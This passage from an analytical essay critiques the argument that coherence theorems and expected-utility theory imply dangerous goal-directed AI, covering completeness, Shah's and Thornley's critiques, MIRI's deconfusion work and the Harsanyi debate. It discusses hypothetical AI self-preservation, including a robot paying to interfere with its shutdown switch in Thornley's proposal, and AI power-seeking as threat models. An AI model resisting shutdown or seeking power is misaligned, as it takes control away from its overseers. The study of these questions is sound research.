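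He compared expected utility to health points in a video game. A character loses points when injured and dies at zero, and one could prove theorems about such games, for instance that more points are always better. Real people also die if injured badly enough. But a doctor who measured patients' health in points would be using a concept nobody has defined for human bodies, and the theorems would make it look better understood than it is.

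Another participant thought the analogy helped the other side, because a proof that doctors who have to ration treatment do best by giving each patient a single score would be a great advance, even if nobody had fully defined "damage". Ngo agreed that such a result could help with rationing, which he likened to the way economists use utility. But he worried about an engineer trying to build an artificial liver with as many health points as possible, who would still need to know about cells, tissues and metabolism. Ngo thought AI designers were in the engineer's position, because they need to know how concepts, instincts and desires work together inside a mind. He suspected that his colleagues rarely discussed these partly because they thought they could talk about utilities instead.

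A third participant said that most utility functions don't look like goals, but hoped that restricting the formalism to a well-chosen subset might capture most of what people mean by the word. Ngo was doubtful. He said the researchers who built symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit rules and symbols, had tried to formalize internal concepts and failed badly, though he admitted the comparison was loose.

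Ngo's suspicion that talk of utilities crowded out other work is hard to check, because we don't know what his colleagues would have discussed otherwise. The substitution of one concept for another is easier to see. Step 4 is about machines that steer toward outcomes in the ordinary sense, but the result used to support it is about which preferences a function can represent. Someone who treats these as the same concept will not notice that the argument needs a premise to connect them.

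### What the utility is about

Ngo had raised a related question in the 2021 dialogues (Ngo and Yudkowsky) when he asked what a utility function assigns its values to, for instance in a human being. The answer matters because, as Shah showed, a utility function over whole histories can fit any behaviour.

Whoever applies the VNM theorem has to choose what the outcomes are, because no axiom specifies them. Even a careful reader of the axioms could miss this choice, whereas completeness is a stated axiom that a reader can examine and doubt.

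The economist Amartya Sen explained in 1993 why it matters how we describe a person's options. Suppose a guest takes nothing when there is one apple left in the bowl, but takes an apple when there are two. If we describe his options as "apple" and "nothing", he seems to have contradicted himself. But he is consistent if we count taking the last apple, which would be impolite, as a different option from taking one of two. Sen argued that we can't judge whether choices are consistent without knowing what the person is trying to do.

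Yudkowsky encountered the same problem when discussing Allais. Someone who takes a guaranteed $1 million might reply that she values the feeling of certainty. Yudkowsky accepts that people can value such feelings, but says they do not fit the expected-utility formalism, which uses probabilities only to multiply utilities. He objects that a minute of comfort is worth very little compared with millions of dollars or human lives.

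This is probably good advice, but it is a judgement about what is worth wanting, and it determines whether the outcomes are sums of money alone or money plus feelings. We can make that judgement for a person because we know roughly what people care about, but nobody can make it in advance for a machine whose preferences are in dispute. Yet Yudkowsky ends his essay with a claim about advanced machines without saying what their preferences would be about.

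### Many theorems and a shared assumption

Yudkowsky describes the coherence theorems as "multiple spotlights all shining on the same core mathematical structure". He also says he knows fewer than 5% of the variants. The spotlight metaphor suggests that if one theorem has a weakness, the others make up for it.

Agreement of this kind can be good evidence. In *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis*, Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2010) defend economic modelling partly on these grounds. Economists change a model's assumptions one by one and check whether the result still holds. The paper extends the philosopher William Wimsatt's account of robustness, in which reaching the same result by independent means gives us confidence in it.

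The independence matters a great deal. Suppose five theorems each have a 20% chance of relying on something that is false of AI. If these chances are independent, the probability that all five fail is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If all five rely on the same doubtful assumption, the probability is 1 in 5, and adding a sixth theorem with that assumption would not lower it.

The theorems people cite for step 1 are closer to the second case. Each either assumes complete preferences or is only about beliefs, so none tests completeness.

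Economists had already run that test. In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), the mathematician Robert Aumann developed a theory parallel to von Neumann and Morgenstern's that drops completeness. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok later showed in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* that, under a technical condition on the possible prizes, a set of utility functions can represent an agent who satisfies the other standard axioms. The agent prefers one lottery to another when all the functions in the set agree on that ranking.

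Suppose a charity can fund a clinic or a school and has two utility functions. The first gives the clinic 3 and the school 1, the second gives the clinic 1 and the school 3, and both give 0 to doing nothing. The charity prefers either project to nothing but cannot rank the clinic against the school, because the two functions disagree. It can still rank some gambles. A coin toss between the two projects has an expected score of 2 on both functions, while a 50% chance of the clinic and otherwise nothing has expected scores of 1.5 and 0.5, so the charity prefers the coin toss.

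Much of expected-utility theory, including the weighting by probabilities, therefore holds without completeness, but the single utility function does not. Step 3 predicts a single function, so it depends on the part that fails. Yudkowsky treated the number of theorems as a reason for confidence, and this is the clearest case in which the formalism seems to have made an author overconfident.

### Exercises for doubters

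When Ngo asked what a utility function assigns values to, Yudkowsky answered that understanding his concept of utility would require "homework exercises I don't know how to prescribe". In one set, students might look for a way to take money from each of several agents that supposedly violate expected utility. He thought doing this a few dozen times would help. He added that most people insist on learning the hard way, when they could foresee what the exercises would teach them and change their minds at once.

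This may be a fair description of how people acquire expertise. A chess coach can't always explain why a position is lost, and a student may have to play many games to see it. But anyone who doubts the conclusion can be told that they haven't done the exercises, or haven't done enough of them. In 2024 someone on LessWrong asked whether anyone had published a collection of such problems, so people could check whether working through them leads to Yudkowsky's conclusions.

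The choice of exercises also matters. A student who practises on circular preferences will find a money pump every time and may come to expect one everywhere. But the standard pump fails in a similar exercise where the agent has a preferential gap and remembers what it has turned down.

During the dialogue, Ngo offered his own example of an agent whose sense of honour leads it to refuse money. Yudkowsky replied that we can often see such a concept as helping to guide someone toward a destination, even if that person never thinks of it that way. When Ngo pointed out that people often don't experience their moral instincts like this, Yudkowsky called it a defect in how well humans understand themselves. Yudkowsky may be right, but it isn't clear what sort of agent would have counted as evidence against his view.

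Experts in subjects without theorems also tell sceptics to get more experience, so expected-utility theory is not the only cause of this habit. But the theory may have made the habit more persuasive, because "homework" suggests a subject in which someone has already worked out the answers.

### How far a proof reaches

The philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright has studied the general problem in economics. In *The vanity of rigour in economics* (2007), she defends economists against the usual complaint that their models are unrealistic. A frictionless plane is unrealistic too, but rolling balls down a plane made as smooth as possible let Galileo see what gravity does by itself. Some unrealistic assumptions in economic models also help isolate a single cause. Others can be thoroughly misleading, and she thinks economists may find these hard to avoid.

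A proof guarantees its conclusion only where its assumptions hold, and demanding assumptions hold in fewer cases. Similarly, a well-run medical trial can show that a drug worked for its participants, but someone still has to argue that other patients are relevantly like them.

Cartwright's comparison helps sort the assumptions in the argument about AI. Unlimited computing power is a bit like a frictionless plane. We can assume it to see where a tendency to avoid losses would lead, then ask how far a real system falls short. Completeness would be like this only if agents had a natural tendency toward complete preferences that other things obstruct. Wentworth and Lorell tried to show that agents do have this tendency, using an argument about contracts between subagents. Without such an argument, we assume completeness because the proof needs it to produce a single scale.

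Economics also has a professional culture that rewards deduction. Cartwright (2025), in *Is Economics Queen of the Social Sciences?*, quotes a description of the subject in which anyone who argues from examples is "anecdotal" and no longer counts as an economist. Writers on AI risk had no such rule. Yudkowsky's essay consists largely of examples, and he says it contains no proofs, so too much rigour can hardly explain what went wrong there. Readers may have trusted the argument because they assumed proofs existed elsewhere.

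The people who wrote those proofs were often more doubtful than the people who cited them. In 1944, von Neumann and Morgenstern questioned whether it was appropriate, or even convenient, to assume that preferences are complete. Aumann called completeness perhaps the most questionable axiom of all. He thought that, like the others, it describes real life inaccurately, but that unlike them it is hard to accept even as an ideal. EJT challenged completeness in 2023, but the theory's founders had doubted it from the start.

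### Harsanyi and the sum of utilities

Critics have said that people also drew too much from VNM utility in an earlier debate. In the 1950s the economist John Harsanyi used the theory to defend utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the total well-being they contain. Greaves notes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that classical utilitarians had given almost no reason for simply adding people's well-being together rather than, for example, giving extra weight to people who are worse off.

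Harsanyi assumed that each person's preferences over lotteries, and society's, satisfy the VNM axioms. He also assumed that society prefers one lottery to another whenever the first is better for someone and worse for nobody. He proved that society must then rank lotteries by a weighted sum of the individuals' VNM utilities.

Sen accepted the proof but denied that it had much to do with utilitarianism. *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015) quotes him calling the result "primarily a representation theorem". VNM utilities describe how people choose under risk, and the axioms don't make those utilities a measure of well-being.

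Suppose one policy gives Ann a well-being of 100 and Ben 0, while another gives each 36. The totals are 100 and 72, so a classical utilitarian picks the first. But suppose Ann and Ben are both cautious, and each has a VNM utility equal to the square root of their well-being. Their utilities sum to 10 under the first policy and 12 under the second, so an observer who weights them equally picks the second. Ann, Ben and the observer can satisfy all of Harsanyi's conditions even though the observer disagrees with the classical utilitarian.

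The economist John Weymark, whose chapter *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* made the dispute better known, added that even adding up people's utilities is a matter of convention. If we represented Ann's and Ben's preferences by the squares of their VNM utilities, their rankings would be the same, but society's ranking would no longer follow a simple sum. Fleurbaey and Mongin say this basic point has led to "repeated warnings in decision theory."

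This closely resembles the argument about AI. Harsanyi's critics said he needed a premise linking VNM utility to well-being, and critics of the coherence argument say it needs a premise linking VNM utility to what drives a machine. In both cases, the number in the theorem has the same name as the thing it is supposed to measure.

But Harsanyi has defenders. Fleurbaey and Mongin argue that his case was incomplete and not flawed. They start with a classical utilitarian who ranks certain outcomes by total well-being, and assume that this ranking can be extended to lotteries in a way that meets Harsanyi's conditions. For two people with well-being w₁ and w₂, society's utility must then be some function f of the total, and by Harsanyi's theorem it must also be a sum of one function for each person:

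f(w₁ + w₂) = f₁(w₁) + f₂(w₂)

Under some technical conditions, only straight-line functions satisfy this equation. A square root does not, so the added assumption rules out the case of Ann and Ben. VNM utility then measures well-being, although the theorem still allows an observer to weight people differently.

Greaves defends Harsanyi in another way, arguing that before decision theory, "well-being" probably did not refer to one precise quantity. If so, Harsanyi could not have confused VNM utility with such a quantity, and he was entitled to suggest VNM utility as a precise meaning for the term. She calls the criticism "a semantic storm in a teacup". Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, conceded that he and Sen had overlooked a feature of expected-utility theory, though he still found fault with the proposal that relied on that feature.

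Greaves's defence applies less well to the writers on AI. "Goal-directedness" has no agreed formal definition either, so perhaps they were only making a vague idea precise. But whether a machine resists shutdown doesn't depend on how we define "goal", whereas how much well-being a policy contains may partly depend on which scale we adopt. Fleurbaey and Mongin's approach applies better to AI. They identified the missing premise and proved what follows from it, much as Wentworth and Lorell later did by assuming that utility depends on final states.

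Two cases with the same structure make it more plausible that the word "utility" misleads people, including experts, but they don't show how often this happens. Economists use VNM utilities constantly without drawing dramatic conclusions, and nobody remembers the times when a theorem caused no confusion. Fleurbaey and Mongin's account of the dispute also suggests another explanation. Economists who already rejected utilitarianism tended to accept Sen's criticism without examining it further, while those who used utilitarian methods made little effort to answer it. People who already expected dangerous AI may have had just as little reason to look closely at a theorem that seemed to support them.

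### Whether the belief needed the theorems

The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised similar fears in 2012 without using the coherence theorems. In *The Superintelligent Will* he argued that an intelligent agent with almost any final goal would have reason to preserve itself and acquire resources, because doing so would help it achieve the goal. He assumed that the agent has goals and is good at finding means to them, so he did not need to derive the goals from axioms about lotteries. He had read and discussed Omohundro's work, so he did not arrive at the argument independently, but it shows that the fear does not depend on the theorems.

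Some people have also stopped relying on expected-utility theory but still fear AI. One writer on the Effective Altruism Forum wrote in 2022 that they no longer expected powerful AI to maximise expected utility, and thought talk of such maximisers was at best a distraction. They still regarded AI as an existential threat because selection and competition could favour systems that seek power. Shah argued that the theorems did not imply that AI would be goal-directed, but still expected people to build goal-directed AI. On this evidence, expected-utility theory was not the source of the belief that AI is dangerous, except perhaps for a few readers who came to that belief through Omohundro.

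It is harder to say whether the theory raised confidence. In Ngo and Yudkowsky, Ngo asked which successful predictions supported expected utility as a theory of intelligent agents. Yudkowsky's best evidence was that humans, whom evolution had shaped to survive on the savanna, went to the moon in the Apollo programme. He said we have only two major examples of general optimisation, natural selection and human beings, and have to reason from those. The theory predicts that people want some things more than others, expect some things more than others, and combine the two when they choose. He thought these predictions were so obvious that people did not give the theory credit for them.

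Ngo replied that people easily overestimate how much the evidence favours an elegant theory that fits what they already know. The usual protection is to make new predictions and test them. He was not sure whether expected utility was a deep theory or a shallow one, but he expected a deep one to have helped explain something unexpected by now. Yudkowsky said he would love to have such predictions, and that he was not claiming the certainty of thermodynamics, where he could dismiss a perpetual motion machine without debate. But he put the chance that an unforeseen "miracle" would save humanity at less than 10%.

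His stated reasons for confidence were mostly about humans and evolution, although he interpreted both in terms of expected utility. Other readers may have relied more on the mathematics. Bales calls the argument "surprisingly simple" and says it seems to allow predictions about future AI, in a field where it is hard to speculate with confidence. People would understandably welcome such an argument, and the theory probably raised some people's confidence, but the record doesn't show how many or by how much.

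The best-supported claim is that the formalism hid assumptions, which happened in two ways. Every statement of the VNM axioms includes completeness, so that assumption was hidden only when writers stopped stating the axioms and referred to "coherence theorems" in general. EJT complains that authors are often hazy about which theorems they mean, and argues that if they had tried to be precise, they would have discovered that no such theorems exist. In this case, writers used too little of the formalism. But the axioms do not mention the assumption about outcomes, so someone could check all four and still not realise that a prediction about AI depends on it.

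## The case that formal analysis corrected it

The critics who exposed these hidden assumptions used the same axioms and definitions as the people who had overlooked them. So although expected-utility theory may have given a prediction about AI more authority than it deserved, it also let critics find where the prediction went beyond the mathematics. MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, calls research with this kind of aim "deconfusion".

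### Deconfusion

In a 2018 account of MIRI's research, Nate Soares, then its director, defined deconfusion as making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". Other MIRI staff wrote parts of the account, but Soares endorsed all of it.

His main example is infinity. At ten, he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if he subtracted infinity from both sides, which seems to leave 8 = 0. He thinks the best mathematicians of 1700 were just as muddled. In the nineteenth century, Georg Cantor gave a better concept, in which two collections have the same size if we can pair off their members with none left over.

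Suppose we put eight new items in front of the list 1, 2, 3 and so on. We can pair the new items with the numbers 1 to 8, the old 1 with 9, the old 2 with 10, and so on forever, so the longer list is the same size as the original. Subtracting infinity from infinity, however, has no single answer. If we take infinitely many numbers off the original list, we might have none left (if we remove them all), eight left (if we remove everything above 8) or infinitely many left (if we remove the even ones). The child mistakenly assumed that subtracting infinity always gives one result.

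By the age of twenty Soares could reason about infinity without this confusion. He was no cleverer than the mathematicians of 1700, but he had learned concepts that later mathematicians worked out. He gives a similar account of electromagnetism: Michael Faraday filled hundreds of pages with notes and diagrams that James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into three lines. Soares wanted similarly clear concepts for AI. He admitted that if pressed to explain "optimization", or "aiming" a system at a task, he would have to be careful to avoid talking nonsense.

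### Why precision helps critics

Suppose someone says that clever machines will want things, and a critic points to a chess program that plays brilliantly and wants nothing. The first person can reply that the program isn't clever in the relevant sense, or that it does want to win, and it isn't clear what would settle the matter.

Step 1 of the coherence argument is easier to test than Yudkowsky's 2021 claim that "certain structures of cognition" make agents good at things. Step 1 makes a claim about every agent without a utility function, and its terms are defined, so a single agent can refute it, and EJT described one. Yudkowsky may be right, but he gave no definition that would let a critic construct a counterexample, so it is hard to see how anyone could show that he was wrong.

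The main argument for crediting the formalism with the correction is that it made the original claim exact enough for somebody else to check. This argument holds even if the claim was false or carelessly made.

### Finding the mistake in Omohundro's derivation

Omohundro's work is a good test of this argument because he tried to write out a proof in the appendix to his 2007 paper. EJT quotes him as aiming to derive von Neumann and Morgenstern's result "from a lack of vulnerabilities rather than from given axioms". He thought the usual axiomatic presentations were long and complex, and he wanted to convey the intuitive idea.

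EJT finds that Omohundro's derivation overlooks completeness. As a result, Omohundro treats non-circular preferences as though they must be transitive, and then transitive preferences as though they must rank every option.

With three options, an agent can compare three pairs. For each pair, it might strictly prefer one option, strictly prefer the other, or have no strict preference, which makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible patterns. Two of these are circular, like the preferences of Omohundro's driver who keeps going round the same three cities. An agent that avoids such circles could have any of the other 25.

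In six of those 25 patterns, the agent prefers one option to a second and the second to a third, but has no strict preference between the first and the third. These violate transitivity, which leaves 19. In six more, the agent prefers one option to another but has no strict preference between either of them and the third, as in the example of the egg and the album, so no utility function fits. Omohundro needed to narrow the 27 patterns to the remaining 13, but ruling out circles only narrows them to 25.

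He could not assume that an agent is indifferent whenever it has no strict preference, because that assumption is completeness, one of the things he had to prove. With it, a trader could have exploited the other twelve patterns by adding small bonuses to the options, since an indifferent agent will switch for any bonus.

EJT also finds that Omohundro overlooks continuity in his derivation. Green's 1987 paper, which Omohundro said he was simplifying, doesn't prove either axiom, because Green assumes both.

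Omohundro stated what he was deriving and named his source, so EJT could identify the missing assumption in a few sentences. This supports the claim that precision makes errors easier to find. But the mistake may have arisen because Omohundro set aside the ordinary list of VNM axioms, which includes completeness, usually at the top, to make the argument more intuitive.

### Who made the corrections

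Shah published his criticism of step 4 eleven years after Omohundro's talk of September 2007. He used a simple construction, a utility function that gives 1 to whatever the agent does anyway. Grace notes that others had already observed that every behaviour fits some utility function, so Shah's contribution was to explain what this meant for the argument about AI.

In a footnote, Grace also points to a related argument by Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology. In section 6.4 of *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler argued that a system of rational agents need not maximise any utility function, even if each of its members does. There is no standard way to combine the members' utilities into one, and interacting rational agents can reach a result that they all like less than some alternative.

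Drexler expected advanced AI to consist largely of many specialised services instead of one agent with a single aim. A company might use one program to propose designs for a bridge, another to look for faults in them, and a third to estimate costs. The first two may work against each other, to the company's benefit. Someone could apply the coherence argument to each program and still learn very little about what the collection would do. Shah had asked what follows if an AI system is coherent, while Drexler questioned whether a system with coherent parts has to be coherent as a whole.

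Thornley, a philosopher, published his criticism of step 1 in February 2023, more than fifteen years after Omohundro's talk. He wrote it during a philosophy fellowship run by the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. He checked what the cited theorems say, applied a distinction between gaps and indifference that philosophers already used, and gave a short proof that his agent never has to act against its preferences. Petersen's more substantial theorems about such agents came later.

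The corrections used only mathematics that was already available in 2007. Aumann had published a version of utility theory without completeness in 1962. The corrections therefore seem to owe more to careful reading than to new formal research. That reading still depended on the formal definitions, because the difference between a gap in preferences and indifference is easy to miss in ordinary language.

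### Fifteen years without a check

It is odd that step 1 lasted so long if it was so easy to check. EJT raises this himself, writing that to find the error "we only have to look up" what the cited theorems say.

One answer is that precision only makes correction possible, and someone still has to look for the error. EJT's own rule failed in cases involving chance, which went unnoticed until a commenter pointed it out. The proof in Omohundro's appendix was also exact enough to check, but apparently nobody published a similar criticism of it before 2023. Unlike that proof, EJT's rule had readers who wanted to find something wrong with it.

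People who doubted that advanced AI would be dangerous could attack other parts of the argument, by questioning whether a utility function amounts to a goal or whether developers would build such systems. Those who accepted the argument often referred readers to someone else for the details. Shah linked to an explanation of the coherence arguments, and Yudkowsky referred to "professional-grade" theorems, none of which establishes step 1. Readers could have checked these references, but each writer's confidence made checking seem less necessary.

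The record is also slightly better than EJT suggests. As he acknowledges, Wentworth's committee of subagents already avoided the usual money pump, so most of a counterexample existed before 2023. Other writers kept citing coherence theorems anyway.

### The institute that wanted deconfusion

MIRI supported both deconfusion and the argument that needed correcting. In 2007, when it was still called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, it had the video of Omohundro's talk on its website. According to Self-Aware Systems (2009), the website of Omohundro's company, the institute interviewed him about self-improving AI the month after the talk. Ten years later, Yudkowsky wrote the best-known version of the argument. If deconfusion protects researchers from talking nonsense, MIRI's staff seem more likely than most people to have noticed the problem.

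A defender could answer that Nate Soares never claimed that MIRI had finished its work. His list of its successes includes several theories of decision-making and logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. The list does not include coherence theorems. He also said he was still confused about optimisation, among other subjects.

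This is a fair reply, but it doesn't explain how researchers can tell when they have become less confused. Soares wrote that, for now, people would have to judge MIRI's progress mostly from abstract arguments, with only weak support from practical demonstrations. Someone who has grown used to a faulty argument might feel the same relief as someone who has understood the subject. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* gave readers examples and the names of some theorems, whereas Cantor gave his readers proofs they could check line by line.

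In the same account, Soares announced that MIRI would no longer share its research by default, partly out of concern about how others might use the results. That policy makes outside corrections harder. Shah and Thornley could correct the coherence argument because its supporters had published it. The main texts were public throughout, so secrecy doesn't explain why the correction took so long.

### Corrections that repeated an error

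EJT's appendix quotes fourteen papers, posts and talks that claim coherence theorems exist. One is Shah's 2018 post, which states that anyone who departs from expected-utility theory "must be executing a dominated strategy". Shah summarised the argument he was criticising as going from "no Dutch booking" to the VNM axioms, and from the axioms to AI risk. He accepted the first step and disputed the second.

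This doesn't damage Shah's conclusion. Step 4 doesn't follow even if step 1 is true, and if step 1 is false, the argument fails earlier. Shah seems to have believed step 1, rather than granting it for the sake of argument. His post shows that someone can find the flaw in one step and still repeat a mistake in the step before it.

EJT's list also includes Grace's 2021 reply to Shah, where the mistake matters more. Grace argued that incoherent agents have a reason to reform because they lose things they value. That may well be true of an agent that changes its exchange rate between red and blue balls from one trade to the next. But an agent with preferential gaps that follows EJT's rule loses nothing, so it has no such reason to fill the gaps. Grace's force for coherence therefore applies to only some violations of the axioms. She might have made that distinction in 2021 if someone had already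 corrected step 1.

### What agent-foundations research is for

MIRI's theoretical work aims to improve our formal understanding of agents. In standard models, an agent is separate from the world it acts on and knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Agent foundations researchers study what happens when neither is true, for example when an agent has to reason about itself as one physical object among others.

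In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, Rice and Manheim (2022) sort the reasons people have given for thinking that research on such designs will make AI safer into four cases. They drew on published and informal writing and consulted people with stated views, because the two sides did not seem to agree on what they were disagreeing about.

The most modest case, incidental utility, is that the research may teach us something useful about safety, such as how a flawed decision procedure could make a system fail, even if other kinds of research would teach us more. Supporters of the more ambitious deconfusion case think we need to become less confused about agency before we can hope to make advanced AI do what people want. They don't require the research to produce an exact theory, as long as people end up much less confused.

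The other two cases do require an exact theory. In the precise specification case, the theory would let engineers build at least one advanced system whose reasoning they understood from the ground up. In the prediction case, it would let them predict roughly what any system will do, including one that someone else trained by methods nobody fully understands. Rice and Manheim compare this to the difference between "there exists" and "for all" in logic.

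The coherence argument belongs with the prediction case, because its proponents hoped to use a theory of rational choice to predict how advanced AI would behave, whatever its design. Rice and Manheim call a theory precise if it can support at least two further levels of reasoning, and imprecise if it can support at most one, as a useful analogy does. Reasoning from axioms about preferences to a utility function, then to an AI's behaviour, and then to a threat to humanity takes several levels. Each level adds an assumption about what the previous one left out, and Shah and EJT each found an assumption that fails.

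The corrections are good evidence for incidental utility, since people who understood the theory removed a bad argument from an important debate. They are weaker evidence for the deconfusion case, because they show that definitions can reduce confusion but not that safety is hopeless without such work. They don't support the prediction case at all, because both critics showed that the theory predicts less than people had thought. Shah also did not share the more ambitious hopes for this research, and Rice and Manheim cite him among the critics of the precise specification case.

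Bales draws a different lesson from the argument's failure. He recommends using several models of advanced AI instead of one. He adds that working out what goals, if any, a system is likely to develop sometimes matters more than having a formal model of how it makes decisions. On this view, formal analysis helped mainly by showing that some of the effort should go into other kinds of work.

### Building agents with gaps

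Thornley later used incomplete preferences as a design for AI. He calls the general approach of using ideas from decision theory to design and train artificial agents "constructive decision theory." He mainly applies it to the problem of making a system useful without giving it a reason to resist shutdown.

*The Shutdown Problem: Incomplete Preferences as a Solution* (2024) proposed training agents to have preferences only between futures of the same length. Such an agent can prefer one future to another if both end in shutdown at noon, but it has no preference between a future that ends at noon and one that ends at one o'clock.

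Suppose a robot collects coins. There is a 50% chance that its owner will switch it off at noon, when it will have 3 coins. Otherwise she will switch it off at one o'clock, when it will have 9. The robot can pay one coin to interfere with the switch, which cuts the chance of shutdown at noon to 10%. A robot that maximises its expected number of coins will pay, because 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.4 is more than 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 9 = 6. Thornley's agent instead compares paying with not paying separately for each shutdown time. Paying leaves it with 2 coins instead of 3 if shutdown comes at noon, and 8 instead of 9 if it comes at one o'clock, so it doesn't pay.

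If the robot could interfere with the switch without giving anything up, this comparison would give it no reason to leave the switch alone. Thornley answers that an agent will always have to give up at least a little of what it wants to resist shutdown. In a later experiment, he and several colleagues trained simple agents in small grid worlds, reducing the reward for an episode length each time an agent chose it again. The agents learned to collect coins effectively while choosing more or less randomly between shorter and longer episodes. This shows that training can produce roughly the right kind of preferences in a very simple setting, but not that the gaps would persist in a much more capable system. It also doesn't settle Petersen's worry about trammelling.

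Thornley's proposal makes a much smaller claim than the coherence argument did. He needs only one kind of capable agent that accepts shutdown, so he doesn't have to predict what every advanced AI will be like. If all capable agents had to have complete preferences, there would have been little point in looking for such an agent.

### Newer work on power

Other philosophers have recently used decision theory to examine step 4, asking how often an agent's preferences would lead it to seek power. Shah and Thornley both left that question open, but it is hard to tell how far their criticisms prompted this work.

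In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), J. Dmitri Gallow considered agents with randomly selected desires. He found that rationality makes three kinds of choice more likely: those that leave less to chance, those that preserve the agent's present desires, and those that give it more choices later. He found no such tendency toward gathering resources or the other behaviours on Bostrom's list, and concluded that the results at best weakly support the claim that superintelligent AI would probably be catastrophic.

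These tendencies can be slight. Suppose an agent can choose either of two certain outcomes or an even gamble between two others, and we draw each outcome's value at random between 0 and 1. The gamble is worth the average of two values, which is less likely to be very high than a single value. The gamble is therefore the best option 7 times in 24, compared with 8 times in 24 if the agent had no tendency to avoid chance.

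In *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025), Christian Tarsney concluded that there is some truth in the idea that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but that the idea may not help us predict much. Often we can't say which of two options gives an agent more power until we know what it wants. If one option gives it control of a port and another a television station, the answer depends on whether it wants to move goods or change people's minds. Tarsney found the idea more useful for predicting the behavior of agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

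Gallow and Tarsney both state their premises about what agents want, and both reach weaker conclusions than Omohundro did in 2008 about his chess-playing robot. Formal work has replaced one sweeping prediction with several narrower ones that apply under stated conditions, but it hasn't shown that the worry is unfounded.

### How far the correction spread

By April 2024, more than twenty other posts and comments had linked to Thornley's post, including reviews of AI safety research and arguments about whether to pause AI development. One critic commented on the post that, having seen people cite it elsewhere, they had come back to explain why they thought it was wrong. *Let's look for coherence theorems*, published three months after Thornley's post, has a title that implies the search for such theorems is not over.

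A more recent forum post suggests that the old argument is still around. Its author describes a "common" view that useful AI won't be exploitable, so it will maximise a utility function, so it will be dangerous. To refute this view, the author imagines a trading program whose only goal is profit. A second program scores 1 for copying the first whenever the first would make a legal trade, and 1 for making no trade whenever the first would break the law. The second program maximises its utility function perfectly, makes money and obeys the law.

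This is Shah's construction, which was several years old by then. The author thanks Shah for making the case over the years, and says that the old argument often stands in for more realistic worries about how companies will train and supervise AI. The author covers Thornley's criticism in one sentence, which begins "As far as I understand it". In this case, at least, the argument about utility functions seems to have spread further than the argument about completeness.

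The author remembers a chilly response on first questioning the argument about ten years earlier, when it was very common. They don't know how common it is now, but expect that many people on the edges of AI safety, and perhaps some experts, still half-remember some version of it. This is one person's impression, but the dispute under Shah's post in 2026 also suggests that the argument persists. The people defending the old conclusion there, however, relied mainly on how developers train AI.

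In another recent exchange, someone accepted that expected-utility theory has gaps but still defended its prediction about AI. They compared rejecting the prediction because of those gaps to rejecting one of Newton's because his theory of gravity has gaps. Another person replied that Newton's theory is extremely accurate in almost every situation on Earth, and that we can tell when it will fail, but people, animals and language models routinely depart from expected-utility maximisation in ordinary life.

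## The sociotechnical critique of formalism, tested on this case

Shah, Thornley and Petersen corrected the coherence argument with the same kind of mathematics that its supporters had cited. Other critics, who study "sociotechnical" systems (technology together with the people and institutions around it), have a more general complaint about formal methods. They argue that some concepts lose part of their meaning when a researcher turns them into a formula, and that a better formula won't restore it. They developed this complaint mainly in debates about fair algorithms, but it might also explain what went wrong with expected utility and AI.

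### The formalism trap

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) describes five mistakes that computer scientists make when they try to build fair machine-learning systems. One of them, the formalism trap, is relying on a mathematical definition that leaves out part of what a social concept means. According to the paper, fairness is procedural, contextual and contestable, so no formula can settle what it requires. A separate mistake, the framing trap, is failing to model the whole system that is supposed to be fair, which may include a judge who ignores an algorithm's advice.

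Fairness is procedural because it depends on how someone reached a decision as well as on the result. As a guideline, US regulators treat a hiring test as suspect if one group's pass rate is below 80% of another's. If 50% of men and 35% of women pass, the ratio is 70%, so the test fails the guideline. A programmer who takes the 80% figure as the definition of discrimination would stop there. A court would also ask whether the test is relevant to the job, and whether the employer refused an equally effective test that discriminated less.

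Fairness is contextual because the same error can matter more in some settings than in others. An employer whose software wrongly passes a job applicant holds an unnecessary interview, but a defendant whom software wrongly labels dangerous may stay in jail. Fairness is also contestable, since people disagree about it and laws and customs change. Selbst and colleagues argue that programmers who build one definition into software take a side in that disagreement, often without telling anyone.

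Sociotechnical critics of formalism accept the use of mathematics, but they recommend asking whose problem each definition solves and giving people a way to challenge the result, such as a hearing where a defence lawyer can dispute a risk score. They also warn against redefining a problem as one that a computer can solve and then claiming to have solved the original.

### Which steps the trap explains

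Step 1 of the coherence argument is that agents with no utility function are liable to pursue dominated strategies. Its terms are technical, and "representable as maximising expected utility" has no richer everyday meaning for the mathematics to leave out. Omohundro and Yudkowsky credited the theorems with a result that none of them contains. They could have avoided the mistake by reading the formulas more literally, so the formalism trap doesn't explain it.

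Step 2, the prediction that advanced AI will not pursue dominated strategies, is closer to the framing trap. Whether a system keeps a harmless inconsistency depends partly on its developers, their competitors and its customers, and a model of one agent facing one trader omits them all. Bales found reasons to doubt step 2 by considering some of them.

Selbst and colleagues also describe a portability trap, in which someone reuses a solution in a setting where its assumptions no longer hold. Completeness may be a harmless assumption about investors, but it is a much stronger assumption about a machine that might have to compare any two possible futures.

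The word "advanced" in step 2 is also a problem. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, note that intelligence is a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates. If a writer counts avoiding dominated strategies as part of being advanced, step 2 is true by definition and gives no evidence about whether the systems that companies build will be advanced in that sense.

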